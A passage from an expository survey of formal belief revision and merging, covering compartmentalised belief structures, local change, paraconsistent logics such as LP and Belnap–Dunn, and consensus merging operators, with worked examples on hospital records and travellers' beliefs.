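| --- | --- | --- |
| r | Work | Yes |
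| ¬r | Work | No |
| w | Garden | Neither |
| o | Work, holiday | Both |
| r ∧ f | Work, holiday | Both |

A short question is less likely to expose a contradiction. If α needs l atoms and each occurs in at most k compartments, the pool contains at most k × l theories. An m-consistent structure therefore never gives the answer "both" if m is at least k × l. There is no such guarantee for Maria's structure, because even a question about one atom can involve two compartments.

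Maria answers yes to r and yes to f, but not to r ∧ f. Adjunction, the rule that anyone who believes two statements also believes their conjunction, therefore fails. Chopra regards this as an advantage and follows the philosopher Henry Kyburg, who used the lottery paradox to argue against the rule. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, it seems reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, but not that all of them will.

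The other losses are harder to defend. Maria explicitly accepts r → o, but when she is asked about r → o, the atom o brings in the holiday beliefs and she answers "both". Modus ponens, the step from p and p → q to q, can fail even without a contradiction. Suppose one compartment has the vocabulary {p} and the belief p, while another has the vocabulary {p, q} and the belief p → q. The agent answers yes to p and to p → q, but q brings in only the second compartment, so the answer to q is "neither". Chopra proves that the classical rules hold if all the statements involved need the same atoms.

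The yes answers can also contradict one another. Chopra discusses the paradox of the bald man, in which someone with no hairs is bald, one more hair never makes a bald person not bald, and someone with 10,000 hairs is not bald. A two-hair version shows the problem. Let bₙ mean that someone with n hairs is bald, and let four compartments hold b₀, b₀ → b₁, b₁ → b₂ and ¬b₂, each with only the atoms its statement needs. A question about any one of these statements doesn't bring in all four compartments, and the answer to each question is yes, although the four statements are jointly inconsistent.

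Merging compartments recovers some conclusions. In another of Chopra's examples, three compartments contain p → q, ¬q ∧ r and r ∧ s. Only the first mentions p, so the answer to the question p is "neither". Merging the first two changes the answer to "no". Coarser compartments never lose information that finer ones provide, but the additional information may turn a "yes" or "no" into "both".

### Revising only the compartments concerned

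A new statement affects only compartments whose vocabularies share an atom with it, and Chopra gives two ways to revise them. Non-merging revision keeps the compartments separate. For each one, it computes the statement's consequences in that compartment's vocabulary, called the statement's "shadow", and revises the compartment's theory by that shadow with an AGM operator.

Suppose Maria learns that the office is closed on Friday and she will not be there, ¬o. The shadow of this information on both the work and the holiday compartment is ¬o, and the garden compartment does not change. The holiday beliefs already imply ¬o, but in the work compartment Maria must give up r or r → o. Dalal's operator, which picks the worlds closest to the old beliefs, keeps r and gives up r → o, because the world where r is true and o is false differs from the old one on a single atom. The work and holiday compartments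 no longer contradict each other, so Maria now answers no to o and yes to r ∧ f.

Non-merging revision can ignore a statement that connects two compartments. If Maria had instead learned that if the flight leaves on Friday, the report is not due (f → ¬r), neither compartment would have changed, because the only consequences of this statement that use just r and o, or just f and o, are tautologies. Chopra accepts this loss to keep the compartments separate.

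Merging revision first combines all the relevant compartments and then revises the combined theory. Chopra's example is someone who keeps beliefs about Turkey, Iraq and Iran separate but, after hearing a lot of news about the Kurds, who live in all three, starts treating the countries as one subject.

Merging would be a poor choice for Maria. The combined work and holiday theory is inconsistent, so it contains every statement in its vocabulary. An AGM operator can still return a consistent result that implies ¬o, but it would return the same result for any other pair of contradictory theories about these atoms, and that result need not keep r or f. The obvious repair is to pool the explicitly accepted statements and take the maximal subsets consistent with ¬o. These are {r, f, f → ¬o} and {r → o, f, f → ¬o}. Both contain f but only one contains r, so Maria keeps her belief about the flight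 and leaves open whether the report is due.

Chopra lists five properties modelled on the AGM postulates:

- Revising a belief structure produces a belief structure.
- The agent believes the new statement afterwards.
- Equivalent new statements have the same effect.
- Revision never yields more information than adding the new statement to the old beliefs without removing anything.
- If the old answer to the new statement was yes or neither, revision just adds it.

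For non-merging revision, Chopra restricts these to statements that fit into one vocabulary or can be split into a few parts that each fit into one. The second property can still fail under this restriction. Suppose one compartment contains x → y and another contains x → ¬y, both with the vocabulary {x, y}, and the agent learns x. The first compartment now implies y and the second implies ¬y. The question x involves both compartments, so the answer is "both" instead of "yes". Merging revision avoids this because only the merged compartment then contains x.

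The list has no counterpart to the last two AGM postulates, which concern conjunctions. The model also drops the AGM requirement that beliefs include everything that follows from them, as the failures of adjunction and modus ponens show.

### Cost and psychological plausibility

Compartments can reduce computation because answering a question requires searching only the atoms of the compartments it brings in. If no compartment's vocabulary has more than s atoms, the search covers at most k × l × s atoms. Suppose an agent has beliefs about 100 atoms, in compartments of at most ten atoms with overlap 2. A question about one atom then involves at most 20 atoms, or about a million worlds instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Finding the smallest vocabulary for the question is hard in the worst case, but the difficulty depends on the length of the question, not the size of the agent's beliefs. A drawback of repeated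 merging is that it enlarges the compartments, which reduces the saving.

The psychological argument rests on everyday examples. Chopra describes a chain from Bill Clinton's problems over Monica Lewinsky to the bombing of Iraq, the price of oil and the fare for a flight to India. Someone may have beliefs about all of these and see the connection only when a newspaper article points it out. This makes overlapping compartments plausible, but it isn't evidence for the model's exact rules. An agent who draws every classical conclusion within a compartment is also still an idealisation. Philosophers still debate the general idea under the name of fragmented belief. Bozdağ (2025), in *Belief Revision Based on Information States*, describes the debate as one about whether beliefs must be consistent and include all their consequences.

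### Belief sequences

In a companion model, presented in *Relevance Sensitive Non-Monotonic Inference on Belief Sequences* (Chopra, Georgatos and Parikh, 2000), the agent never removes anything. Its beliefs are a list of statements in the order it received them, and revision just adds the new statement to the end. The agent deals with contradictions only when someone asks it a question.

A statement is directly relevant to a question if the two share an atom, again using the smallest vocabulary for each. It is k-relevant if a chain of k other statements from the list connects it to the question, each sharing an atom with the next. The agent considers statements from most to least relevant, taking the more recent first in a tie, and stops at a chosen level of relevance. It adds each statement to the pool if the statement is consistent with those already there. The agent then answers yes, no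 or "no information", never "both".

Suppose Maria received her beliefs in the order r, r → o, f, f → ¬o, d → w, and someone asks whether she will be in the office. The directly relevant statements, f → ¬o and r → o, imply neither o nor ¬o. At the next level, f is considered before r because it is more recent. Adding f yields ¬o, so r can't be added without contradiction. Maria answers no, whereas the belief structure gave "both".

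Keeping the whole list of statements allows old beliefs to return. In an example from Chopra and colleagues, an agent hears p, then ¬p ∧ ¬q, then p ∨ q. After the second statement, the agent no longer believes p. The third undermines the second, so p becomes believable again. An agent who had heard only ¬p ∧ ¬q would have given the same answers before the third statement, but would not believe p after it. A model that stores only current beliefs can't distinguish the two agents.

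Each pool is consistent, but different questions can lead to different pools. If Maria considers statements at all levels of relevance, she answers yes to r and yes to f. For r ∧ f, all four work and holiday statements are directly relevant, and f → ¬o, f and r → o enter the pool before r. These three imply ¬r, so Maria answers no to r ∧ f. Chopra and colleagues guarantee consistency only among answers that need the same atoms. They suggest that when someone asks several questions on one occasion, the agent should judge relevance using the atoms from all the questions together.

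Recency is a reasonable tiebreaker if later information tends to be better, as with a corrected timetable. If the statements come from several people, the order in which they spoke is poor evidence of who is right. Chopra and colleagues allow other orderings, such as by the trustworthiness of the sources, but an ordinary merging profile doesn't contain the information needed for that.

### Local change

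Hansson and Wassermann (2002), in *Local change*, derive compartments from the accepted statements themselves. A kernel for α is a set of statements that implies α but stops implying it if any statement is removed. The compartment for α contains all the kernels for α and for ¬α, except inconsistent ones. An agent can then reason, remove beliefs or restore consistency within that compartment and leave the rest alone.

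The compartment for Maria's belief r is larger than her work compartment. One kernel is {r}. Another is {r → o, f, f → ¬o}, which implies ¬r, because Maria would have to be in the office if the report were due, and she won't be. Together these kernels contain all four work and holiday statements, which are jointly inconsistent. In the belief structure the answer to r is yes, whereas local change shows that Maria's other beliefs imply ¬r.

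The contradiction still does not affect the beliefs about the garden. The four contradictory statements imply d → w by explosion, and no smaller subset does, so they form a kernel for it. The rule against inconsistent kernels excludes this one, so the only kernel left is d → w itself, in its own compartment.

Local change therefore finds conflicts that a fixed division can hide, but its compartments can't be determined until someone provides a question or a new statement. Chopra reports that Hansson and Wassermann consider their way of constructing compartments extremely inefficient. Parsia (2009) is more optimistic in *Topic-Sensitive Belief Revision* because, for many logics, programs that can reason with a theory can usually find its kernels too. In *Local Diagnosis*, Wassermann (2000) proposes the same strategy for finding faults in a system, isolating the part of the system's description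 relevant to an observation and diagnosing only that part.

### Parsia's criticisms

Parsia first attacks the psychological argument, in which Chopra and Parikh point out that people who can't answer a question say "I don't know" rather than "I don't know whether an answer follows from my beliefs". They take this as a sign that complexity doesn't hold people back. Parsia replies that people rarely attempt formal derivations and readily admit their beliefs may have consequences they haven't noticed. This reply succeeds against the claim that the model describes human reasoning, but not against the computational argument, which depends only on how many atoms a question involves.

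The second criticism is that requiring each compartment to be consistent forces an agent who accepts both p and ¬p to put them in different compartments, although no two statements are closer in topic. Chopra and Parikh offer a second reading, in which each compartment is a member of a group, but Parsia notes that this doesn't explain why the members should be consistent if most people are not. This criticism succeeds. One could treat each member as a belief structure in turn, but then the consistent units would be parts of members. The model's compartments are best understood as sets of beliefs that an agent considers together, not as topics.

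Parsia also shows how much depends on the division. Suppose an agent accepts a, b → ¬a, c → b and c, and someone asks whether b is true.

| Division into compartments | Statements consulted | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {a, b → ¬a}, {c → b, c} | All four | Both |
| {a}, {b → ¬a}, {c → b, c} | b → ¬a, c → b, c | Yes |
| {a}, {b → ¬a}, {c → b}, {c} | b → ¬a, c → b | Neither |

Chopra accepts that the division into compartments is subjective. This is reasonable if the model describes a person, since two people who accept the same statements may connect them differently. But it isn't justified in a system that combines databases, because the designer could get any of the three answers by rearranging the same records.

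A fourth objection concerns an example about an airline that accepts 120 reservations for 100 seats and assures each customer who asks that they have a seat. Chopra treats this as a set of contradictory beliefs that causes no trouble unless too many passengers turn up. Parsia answers that a sensible theory should imply that the flight is overbooked, not contain a contradiction because of it. Parsia is right, because the airline can consistently believe that it has promised seats to 120 people and has only 100 seats. The example therefore gives no reason to tolerate contradictions.

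Parsia raises three objections to the revision methods: non-merging revision can reject a new statement, neither method provides for new atoms, and new information can merge compartments but not split them. The first objection is the serious one, as the example f → ¬r shows. Further rules could address the other two, for example by opening a new compartment for a new topic, and Chopra leaves a rule for dividing compartments to future work.

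Parsia's alternative divides the accepted statements into the smallest sets that have no atoms in common, and then uses local change within each set. Maria's work and holiday beliefs would form one inconsistent topic and her garden beliefs another. The accepted statements now determine the division, although their wording still affects it. But Maria can no longer reason separately about work and the holiday, which was the reason for allowing overlap.

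### Reading each compartment as a source

If we treat each compartment as a separate source, a belief structure resembles a profile, and its answers to questions take the place of a merged base. Several postulates from the first section then fail. IC1 requires a consistent result, but the yes answers in the two-hair example contradict one another. IC2 requires the merged base to include everything that follows from compatible sources taken together, but if one source believes p and another believes p → q, the structure may give no answer about q.

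IC3, independence of wording, fails if vocabularies are larger than the beliefs require. Suppose one source believes p and another believes ¬p ∧ q. If the first source's vocabulary is {p}, only the second source is used to answer the question q, and the answer is yes. If it is {p, q}, both sources are used and the answer is "both", although the first source's beliefs haven't changed. Giving each source the smallest vocabulary that can express its beliefs avoids this.

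Even with the smallest vocabularies, giving each source its own compartment may not stop a dispute about one topic from affecting beliefs about another. In the previous section's hospital example, unit 1 believed a ∧ c and unit 2 believed ¬a ∧ c, where a is a penicillin allergy and c is diabetes. If we leave out the third unit, everyone agrees on c. But answering the question c uses both units' complete records, which conflict over the allergy, so the answer is "both". The dispute over the allergy has removed the undisputed belief that the patient has diabetes, as it did with the drastic distance.

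The solution is to give each source one compartment per topic, following the finest splitting of its own beliefs. The question c then involves only the diabetes records, and the answer is yes. Adding the third unit's belief ¬c changes the answer to "both". It would stay "both" even if a hundred more units recorded diabetes, because a belief structure is a set and identical compartments count only once. The structure can therefore show that sources disagree, but not how many are on each side.

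Revision also has to respect the boundaries between sources. Non-merging revision makes sense if every source accepts the new information and adjusts its own beliefs. Merging revision combines several sources into one, which loses track of who believed what. Parsia adds the case of two contrarian recluses who live together and discuss everything. They share a vocabulary, but if one accepts a new statement, the other may reject it because the first accepted it. Neither method can represent this, because both require every compartment concerned to accept its part of the new information.

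## Contradictory records kept in a paraconsistent logic

Belief structures tolerate contradictions between compartments but require each compartment to be consistent. A paraconsistent logic changes the rules of inference so that a single body of statements can contain both p and ¬p without implying every statement. Tanaka (2005), in *The AGM Theory and Inconsistent Belief Change*, argues that isolating consistent parts is not enough, because at some point we also have to draw conclusions from the contradictory beliefs.

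Merging tools commonly choose between contradictory entries, but clinicians may need the conflicting information. Imam and MacCaull (2009), in *Integrating Healthcare Ontologies*, therefore used a multi-valued logic to keep contradictory entries when merging parts of SNOMED CT, a clinical terminology, and ICNP, a classification for nursing practice. Both are ontologies, which describe the terms of a field and the relations between them. Cocos, Imam and MacCaull (2012), in *Ontology Merging and Reasoning Using Paraconsistent Logics*, describe a four-valued system with the same aim. Qi, Haase and colleagues (2009), in *Inconsistency-tolerant Reasoning with Networked Ontologies*, gave a four-valued semantics to ALC, a logic for writing ontologies, and built a prototype that reasons with it.

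### Four values for each statement

In two of the earlier hospital records, unit 1 records a penicillin allergy and diabetes, a ∧ c, and unit 2 records diabetes and no penicillin allergy, ¬a ∧ c. The shared file also contains the rule a → d, where d means that the patient must not receive penicillin.

Nuel Belnap imagined a computer that collects reports about atomic statements and stores them without judging them. Ciucci and Dubois (2019), in *A capacity-based framework encompassing Belnap–Dunn logic for reasoning about multisource information*, describe the four values an atom can have:

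- true (1), if some source reports it true and none reports it false
- false (0), if some source reports it false and none reports it true
- both (B), if some source reports it true and another reports it false
- neither (N), if no source reports anything about it

Negation swaps 1 and 0 and leaves B and N unchanged. The tables for "and" and "or" are as follows.

| ∧ | 1 | B | N | 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
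| **1** | 1 | B | N | 0 |
| **B** | B | B | 0 | 0 |
| **N** | N | 0 | N | 0 |
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

| ∨ | 1 | B | N | 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | 1 | B | 1 | B |
| **N** | 1 | 1 | N | N |
| **0** | 1 | B | N | 0 |

The odd entry is B ∧ N = 0. A conjunction is reported true only if both parts are, and reported false if at least one part is. Here the part with value B is reported false and the part with value N is not reported true, so the conjunction is reported false but not true, which is the value 0.

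A conclusion follows in Belnap–Dunn logic if it has the value 1 or B whenever all the premises do. Graham Priest's three-valued Logic of Paradox, LP, uses the same definition but drops N, so its tables are the ones above without the N row and column. LP keeps every classical tautology, while Belnap–Dunn logic has no tautologies because a formula has the value N whenever all its atoms do.

### The lost rule

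Both records hold only if a has the value B, so the file entails both a and ¬a. It also entails c, but not ¬c or any statement about an unrelated atom.

But d doesn't follow either. In both logics a → d abbreviates ¬a ∨ d. Since a is B, ¬a is also B, so the rule holds even if d is false, and modus ponens fails. Classical merging doesn't yield d either. With the rule as the constraint, the Hamming sum keeps c and leaves a and d open.

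One remedy is to write the rule with a different implication. *Source-Sensitive Belief Change* (2017) uses PAC, a logic that adds to LP an implication for which modus ponens holds. With this implication, the file implies d. However, contradictions can then spread along the rules. If the file also contains ¬a → ¬d, it implies ¬d as well, so the advice about penicillin is contradictory too.

Another remedy is to let each source apply the rule to its own record. Ciucci and Dubois call a statement supported if at least one source's base implies it and none implies its negation. It is rejected in the opposite case, conflicting if one base implies it and another implies its negation, and unknown if no base implies either. If both units' bases contain the rule, unit 1's base implies d and unit 2's implies neither d nor ¬d, so d is supported. But if the rule comes from a third source that has no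 information about the patient, no single base implies d, and d is unknown.

LP also loses inferences that have nothing to do with the dispute. If we add the rule c → f, where f means that the patient needs regular glucose checks, f doesn't follow even though c is undisputed, because LP allows models in which c is B and f is false. Priest's solution is to consider only the least inconsistent models, those whose set of B atoms has no other model's set as a proper subset. In these models c is true and not B, so f follows. The rule for a still yields no conclusion, because a is B in every model.

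These conclusions are provisional. If a third unit records ¬c, c becomes B and f no longer follows. The least inconsistent worlds may also support different conclusions. Suppose one source records a, another records c, and a third records that the patient does not have both conditions. We can assign B to a, which gives f, or to c, which gives d, so only d ∨ f follows.

### Why the revision postulates become trivial

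The world that gives every atom the value B satisfies every formula, so in LP no two statements are ever incompatible. R2 requires revision to add a new statement to the old beliefs whenever the two are compatible, so revision in LP is always plain conjunction. Likewise, IC2 read in LP permits only one merging result, the conjunction of everything the sources say and the constraint. This operator also satisfies the other eight postulates, so they no longer distinguish good operators from bad ones.

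*On Paraconsistent Belief Revision in LP* (Schwind, Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2022) shows that revision is still conjunction even if we weaken R2 to require only that learning a tautology ⊤ changes nothing. Because the compatibility condition in R6 always holds, R5 and R6 together make φ ∘ (⊤ ∧ μ) equivalent to (φ ∘ ⊤) ∧ μ. The first formula is equivalent to φ ∘ μ and the second to φ ∧ μ.

Conjunction is a poor way to revise. Suppose a patient's file contains a ∧ ¬a ∧ c, where a means the patient has an allergy and c means the patient has diabetes, and a test then shows that the patient doesn't have diabetes. Adding ¬c by conjunction makes the file contradictory about diabetes as well. A classical revision operator must return a consistent result, so it would also remove the contradiction about the allergy, even though the test was only for diabetes. Schwind and colleagues want an operator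 that can return a ∧ ¬a ∧ ¬c.

Their solution depends on a difference between LP models. If a formula holds in a world, it still holds after we change any value to B. The models of p ∧ q are therefore 11, 1B, B1 and BB, but the last three are there only because of 11. The representative models of a formula are those in which no B can become 1 or 0 without making the formula fail. Expansion, written φ + μ, keeps the representative models of φ that satisfy μ, and it is conclusive if there are any. The new postulates use expansion where the old ones used conjunction:

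- **LP1.** φ ∘ μ implies μ.
- **LP2.** If φ + μ is conclusive, φ ∘ μ is equivalent to it.
- **LP4.** LP-equivalent inputs give LP-equivalent results.
- **LP5.** (φ ∘ μ) + μ′ implies φ ∘ (μ ∧ μ′).
- **LP6.** If (φ ∘ μ) + μ′ is conclusive, φ ∘ (μ ∧ μ′) implies it.

The representation theorem resembles the one for merging. An operator satisfies these five postulates exactly when it comes from assigning each formula φ a ranking of all LP worlds, with ties allowed. The representative models of φ tie at the top, every other world ranks strictly lower, and LP-equivalent formulas share a ranking. To revise φ by μ, we take the best-ranked models of μ, plus any worlds we get from them by changing values to B.

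LP3 replaces R3, which requires a consistent result. Under LP3, if no representative model of φ or μ gives B to certain atoms, then no representative model of the result may do so either. R3 would be too strong, as p ∧ (¬p ∨ q) shows. This formula is classically equivalent to p ∧ q, but in LP it has a second representative model, B0, in which p is contradictory and q is false. If the agent learns ¬q, LP2 requires the result B0, even though both inputs are classically consistent.

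### The price of a contradiction

Schwind and colleagues also generalise Dalal's operator. Changing an atom between true and false adds 1 to the distance, and changing it from either of these to B adds k. The operator selects the models of μ at the smallest distance from a representative model of φ. In the hospital file, (a, c) is initially B1. After the diabetes test, B0 is at distance 1 and BB is at distance k, so the result is a ∧ ¬a ∧ ¬c whenever k is at least 1. If k is less than 1, the operator never retracts anything, and both statements become contradictory.

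A larger example from the same paper shows the effect of k. Twelve atoms are all false, and the new information has four representative models.

| Atoms made true | Atoms made contradictory | Cost if k = 1 | Cost if k = 2 | Cost if k = 13 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 65 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 53 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 29 |
| 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The first three tie when k = 1, and the last two tie when k = 2. Once k exceeds the number of atoms, only the fully consistent world remains.

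These operators also treat unrelated topics separately. In LP, unlike in classical logic, the contradictory base a ∧ ¬a ∧ c splits into a contradiction about a and a belief about c. The operators add up penalties atom by atom, so the earlier argument that Dalal's operator satisfies Parikh's axiom applies here too.

Schwind and colleagues recommend keeping a contradiction until information arrives that resolves it. A serious drawback is that, under their postulates, a plain report of ¬a can never do so. Suppose a conclusive test now shows that the patient has no allergy. The file's only representative model, B1, already satisfies ¬a, because ¬a has the value B there. Expansion is conclusive, and any operator that satisfies LP2 must leave the file unchanged. This happens because LP cannot express that a is false and not also true.

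### Marking statements as safe

Logics of formal inconsistency add a way to say that a statement α is consistent, written ∘α with the circle in front of a single statement. In these logics, α and ¬α together imply everything only if ∘α also holds. If the file contains c, ∘c and ¬c ∨ f, it implies f, because ∘c rules out the case in which c is both true and false. The least inconsistent worlds gave the same conclusion by default, whereas here someone has to state ∘c explicitly.

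*Paraconsistent Belief Revision* (Coniglio, Figallo and Testa, 2024) uses such marks to control which beliefs an agent can give up. An agent strongly accepts α if it believes both α and ∘α. Contraction, the removal of a belief, then has no effect on α until the agent has removed ∘α. Classical revision by α usually removes ¬α before adding α, to avoid passing through a contradiction. Here the agent can add α first, consider the contradictory state and then decide what to remove. In one version, it may reject α itself.

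The agent can therefore settle the dispute over the allergy. After the conclusive test, it removes a and then adds ∘a, so that it strongly rejects the allergy. The postulates guarantee that ¬a survives the removal of a. They allow the agent to drop a statement only if it would help to derive a, and ¬a could do that only together with ¬a → a, which already implies a because a ∨ ¬a is an axiom. But the postulates don't protect the diabetes record c. The file implies a ↔ c because it contains both a and c, and an agent that keeps this equivalence must give up c along with a. Parikh's objection to the AGM postulates therefore applies to this system too.

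Marks also carry a risk, because if the file contains c and ∘c and the agent revises it by ¬c, the file implies everything, as in classical logic. To avoid this, the agent has to withdraw the mark first, and not every logic allows that. In the system RCie, ∘∘α is a theorem, so every mark is itself marked and the agent can never remove it. Coniglio and colleagues prefer a weaker system, RCbr, and use a countermodel built from sets of integers to prove that ∘∘α is not a theorem there.

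RCbr also lets an agent rank its beliefs by entrenchment. Most of these logics can't support such a ranking because they don't always let equivalent statements replace one another. Marked beliefs rank at the top, alongside tautologies.

### Merging databases that use different logics

Martins and Rodrigues (2026), in *Merging and Evolution of Data Bases*, apply the same idea to merging. Each database may use a different logic. Some allow only true and false, while others also allow contradictions, gaps or both. Records can also be marked as certified reliable, which gives six possible values for each atom. Merging combines what the two databases contain about an atom p, and is impossible if the result would contain p, ¬p and a certificate for p.

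| | Certified true | True | Both | No record | False | Certified false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Certified true** | Certified true | Certified true | Impossible | Certified true | Impossible | Impossible |
| **True** | Certified true | True | Both | True | Both | Impossible |
| **Both** | Impossible | Both | Both | Both | Both | Impossible |
| **No record** | Certified true | True | Both | No record | False | Certified false |
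| **False** | Impossible | Both | Both | False | False | Certified false |
| **Certified false** | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Certified false | Certified false | Certified false |

The two hospital records have no certificates, so the allergy becomes "both" and the diabetes record stays true. Databases without certificates can always be merged, but the result may need a more tolerant logic. For example, two databases that allow only true and false merge into one that also allows "both", because they might disagree. Martins and Rodrigues also count the contradictory atoms in a database, and merging can never reduce this number.

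If a laboratory has certified unit 1's allergy record and unit 2 denies it without a certificate, the two structures can't be merged at all, because a single such conflict makes them incompatible. That is too strict for large databases, which almost certainly contain a few wrong entries. It would be more useful to accept the certified record and keep the denial in a log.

Like a belief structure, the merged database doesn't show how many sources are on each side. Repeated merging loses more detail. If one database contains "true" and another "both", the merged value is "both", which hides the fact that one of them had no conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* argues that a computer collecting reports from several four-valued computers needs sixteen values, one for each subset of the original four.

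### Whether to keep contradictions

Ciucci and Dubois call Konieczny and Pino Pérez's merging operators destructive because the operators discard information to restore consistency. Schwind and colleagues add that a repair usually involves arbitrary choices and doesn't represent what the agent currently believes. The hospital file supports both points. A classical merged base that leaves *a* open looks the same as the file of a patient who was never asked about allergies, although a doctor should treat the two patients differently.

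The same choice arises in theories of evidence. *Describing and Quantifying Contradiction between Pieces of Evidence via Belnap Dunn Logic* (Bílková, Frittella and colleagues, 2023) compares several rules for combining conflicting evidence. Yager's rule treats conflict as a lack of information, while Dubois and Prade's rule is based on the assumption that exactly one of the two sources is right. Bílková and colleagues prefer to record the conflict and its topic, and see no need to resolve it.

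The opposing view, which Tanaka attributes to the founders of the AGM theory, is that a rational agent's beliefs must be consistent. Tanaka answers with the paradox of the preface. An author has good reasons for every claim in a book, but also believes that the book contains an error, as all books do. Each of these beliefs is reasonable, but together they are inconsistent, so consistency can't be a condition of all rational belief. The example doesn't show that an agent can act on a direct contradiction, because the author never has to act on p and ¬p together.

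A doctor must either give penicillin or withhold it. This is the best argument for a consistent basis, but it applies to the decision, not to the stored record. *Belief based on inconsistent information* (Bílková, Frittella and colleagues, 2020) separates the two with a two-layer logic. The lower layer holds information that may be contradictory, and the upper layer holds the beliefs an agent bases on it.

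Keeping the contradiction in the record also helps because the best way to resolve it may depend on what is at stake. If two of three units deny the allergy, a majority operator concludes ¬a. But if another antibiotic works equally well, the doctor should still avoid penicillin, so the doctor needs to know that one unit reported an allergy.

But decisions that depend on each other need a single consistent view of the facts. If a hospital resolves the contradiction separately for each decision, it might withhold penicillin because the patient may be allergic and also cancel the allergy test because the patient probably isn't. Each choice has some support in the file, but together they leave the patient without the drug and without a way to find out whether that is necessary. Choosing a consistent view is the merging problem again, so a paraconsistent record only postpones merging until someone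 knows what the result is for.

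## Three people who disagree: weakening the result so that nobody is contradicted

Merging can avoid overruling anyone either by keeping both sides of a dispute in a paraconsistent record or by making a consistent merged base weak enough to leave the dispute open. Schwind and Marquis (2018), in *On Consensus in Belief Merging*, study the second option using the example of three travellers who have to catch a train at the Gare Saint-Lazare in Paris. Let a mean that the station is south of the city centre, b that it is east of the centre, and c that one can reach it from Charles de Gaulle airport in under 30 minutes.

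- Alice believes that the station is to the north and west, ¬a ∧ ¬b. Her models are 000 and 001.
- Bob believes that it is to the south and takes at least 30 minutes to reach, a ∧ ¬c. His models are 100 and 110.
- Charlie believes that it is to the north and takes less than 30 minutes, ¬a ∧ c. His models are 001 and 011.

There is no constraint. The table gives each world's Hamming distance from each traveller's beliefs.

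| World | Alice | Bob | Charlie | Total | Travellers satisfied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 000 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 001 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 110 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 111 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The Hamming sum returns 000 and 001, which is exactly what Alice believes. It satisfies all nine IC postulates, but its result contradicts Bob, who thinks the station is in the south.

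Schwind and Marquis consider people who are reluctant to change their minds. Each person adds the merged base to their own beliefs if the two are compatible, and otherwise ignores it. Bob would ignore ¬a ∧ ¬b, so he wouldn't learn that the station is in the west, even though he has no reason to dispute it.

### The consensus condition

A merged base is a consensus if it is consistent with every source that is consistent with the constraint. A consensus operator always returns a merged base that is a consensus.

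No single world fits the beliefs of all three travellers, because Bob and Charlie disagree about a. Alice and Charlie have only 001 in common, so the smallest consensus consists of 001 and one of Bob's worlds, for example 100. These two worlds amount to ¬b and exactly one of a and c being true. All three travellers can add this to their beliefs. Alice and Charlie then believe 001 and Bob believes 100. They still disagree about a and c, but they now all believe that the station is in the west.

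A cruder way to include Bob is to admit every world whose total distance is at most 3. This leaves out only 110 and 111, so the result is ¬(a ∧ b). It contradicts nobody, but only Bob learns anything from it, since Alice and Charlie already believe ¬a. It also admits 101, although all three travellers rule out a and c both being true. No other cut-off works better, because a limit of 2 gives the Hamming sum's result and 100 is tied with three other worlds at 3.

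### The postulates that have to go

Every consensus operator satisfies IC4, the fairness postulate, because a result compatible with every source doesn't favour one of two sources over the other. But no consensus operator can satisfy both IC2 and IC6, by an argument much like the first section's about arbitration. If one source believes p and another believes ¬p, a consensus leaves p open. When a second source for ¬p joins, IC2 and IC6 require the result to imply ¬p, which contradicts the source that believes p. A consensus operator also can't satisfy both IC2 and the majority postulate, since enough copies of ¬p would force the result to imply ¬p.

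Schwind and Marquis give up IC6 rather than IC2, because without IC2 an operator could ignore the sources and return the constraint. Two very cautious operators then satisfy the other eight postulates, but none of the travellers learns anything new from either. When the sources conflict, full meet merging returns just the constraint, here all eight worlds, and basic merging returns every permitted world that satisfies at least one source, here five.

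Much of this caution is due to IC8. Suppose a consensus operator satisfies IC0 and IC8, and its result leaves out one of Bob's worlds, say 110. To be compatible with Charlie, the result must include some world w that Bob rejects. Now tighten the constraint to permit only 110 and w. Since w was in the earlier result and is still permitted, 110 stays out by IC8, and the new result is w alone. But Bob's beliefs are consistent with the new constraint, which permits 110, so the result should be compatible with them, and it is not. The operator must therefore include all of Bob's worlds. The same argument works for Alice and Charlie, each of whom disagrees with Bob. Any consensus operator that satisfies IC0 and IC8 must return at least the five worlds of basic merging.

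Schwind and Marquis therefore drop IC8 as well and propose two families of operators that say more.

Pareto operators eliminate a world if another permitted world is at least as close to every source and closer to at least one. With the Hamming distance, 000 eliminates 010, 101 and 111, while 001 eliminates 011 and 100 eliminates 110. The result is 000, 001 or 100, from which Bob and Charlie learn ¬b. Pareto operators always produce a consensus, because one of Bob's worlds can be eliminated only by another of his worlds, so at least one of them survives. They satisfy every postulate except IC6 and IC8. With the drastic distance, the Pareto result is 001, 100 or 110, which is the disjunction of the maximal consistent subsets when each base counts as one formula.

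The operators written ∇ treat each source in turn as if it were certainly right. They use its beliefs as a constraint, merge the other sources under it, and finally join all the results with "or". Using GMIN for the merging, we get the following:

- If Alice is right, the choice is between 000, at distance 1 from both Bob and Charlie, and 001, at distance 2 from Bob and 0 from Charlie. GMIN prefers 001.
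- If Bob is right, 100 is closer to Alice than 110 and equally far from Charlie, so the result is 100.
- If Charlie is right, 001 is closer to Alice than 011 and equally far from Bob, so the result is 001.

Together these give the two-world consensus. If the sum replaces GMIN, Alice's two worlds tie and the result is the same as for Hamming Pareto. The ∇ operators built from IC operators fail to satisfy IC5 as well as IC6 and IC8. For two sources and no constraint, these ∇ operators are the same as the arbitration operators of Liberatore and Schaerf. *A general approach to belief change in answer set programming* (2009) lists the postulates for the arbitration operators, and two of them already require the result to imply the disjunction of the two bases and to be consistent with each.

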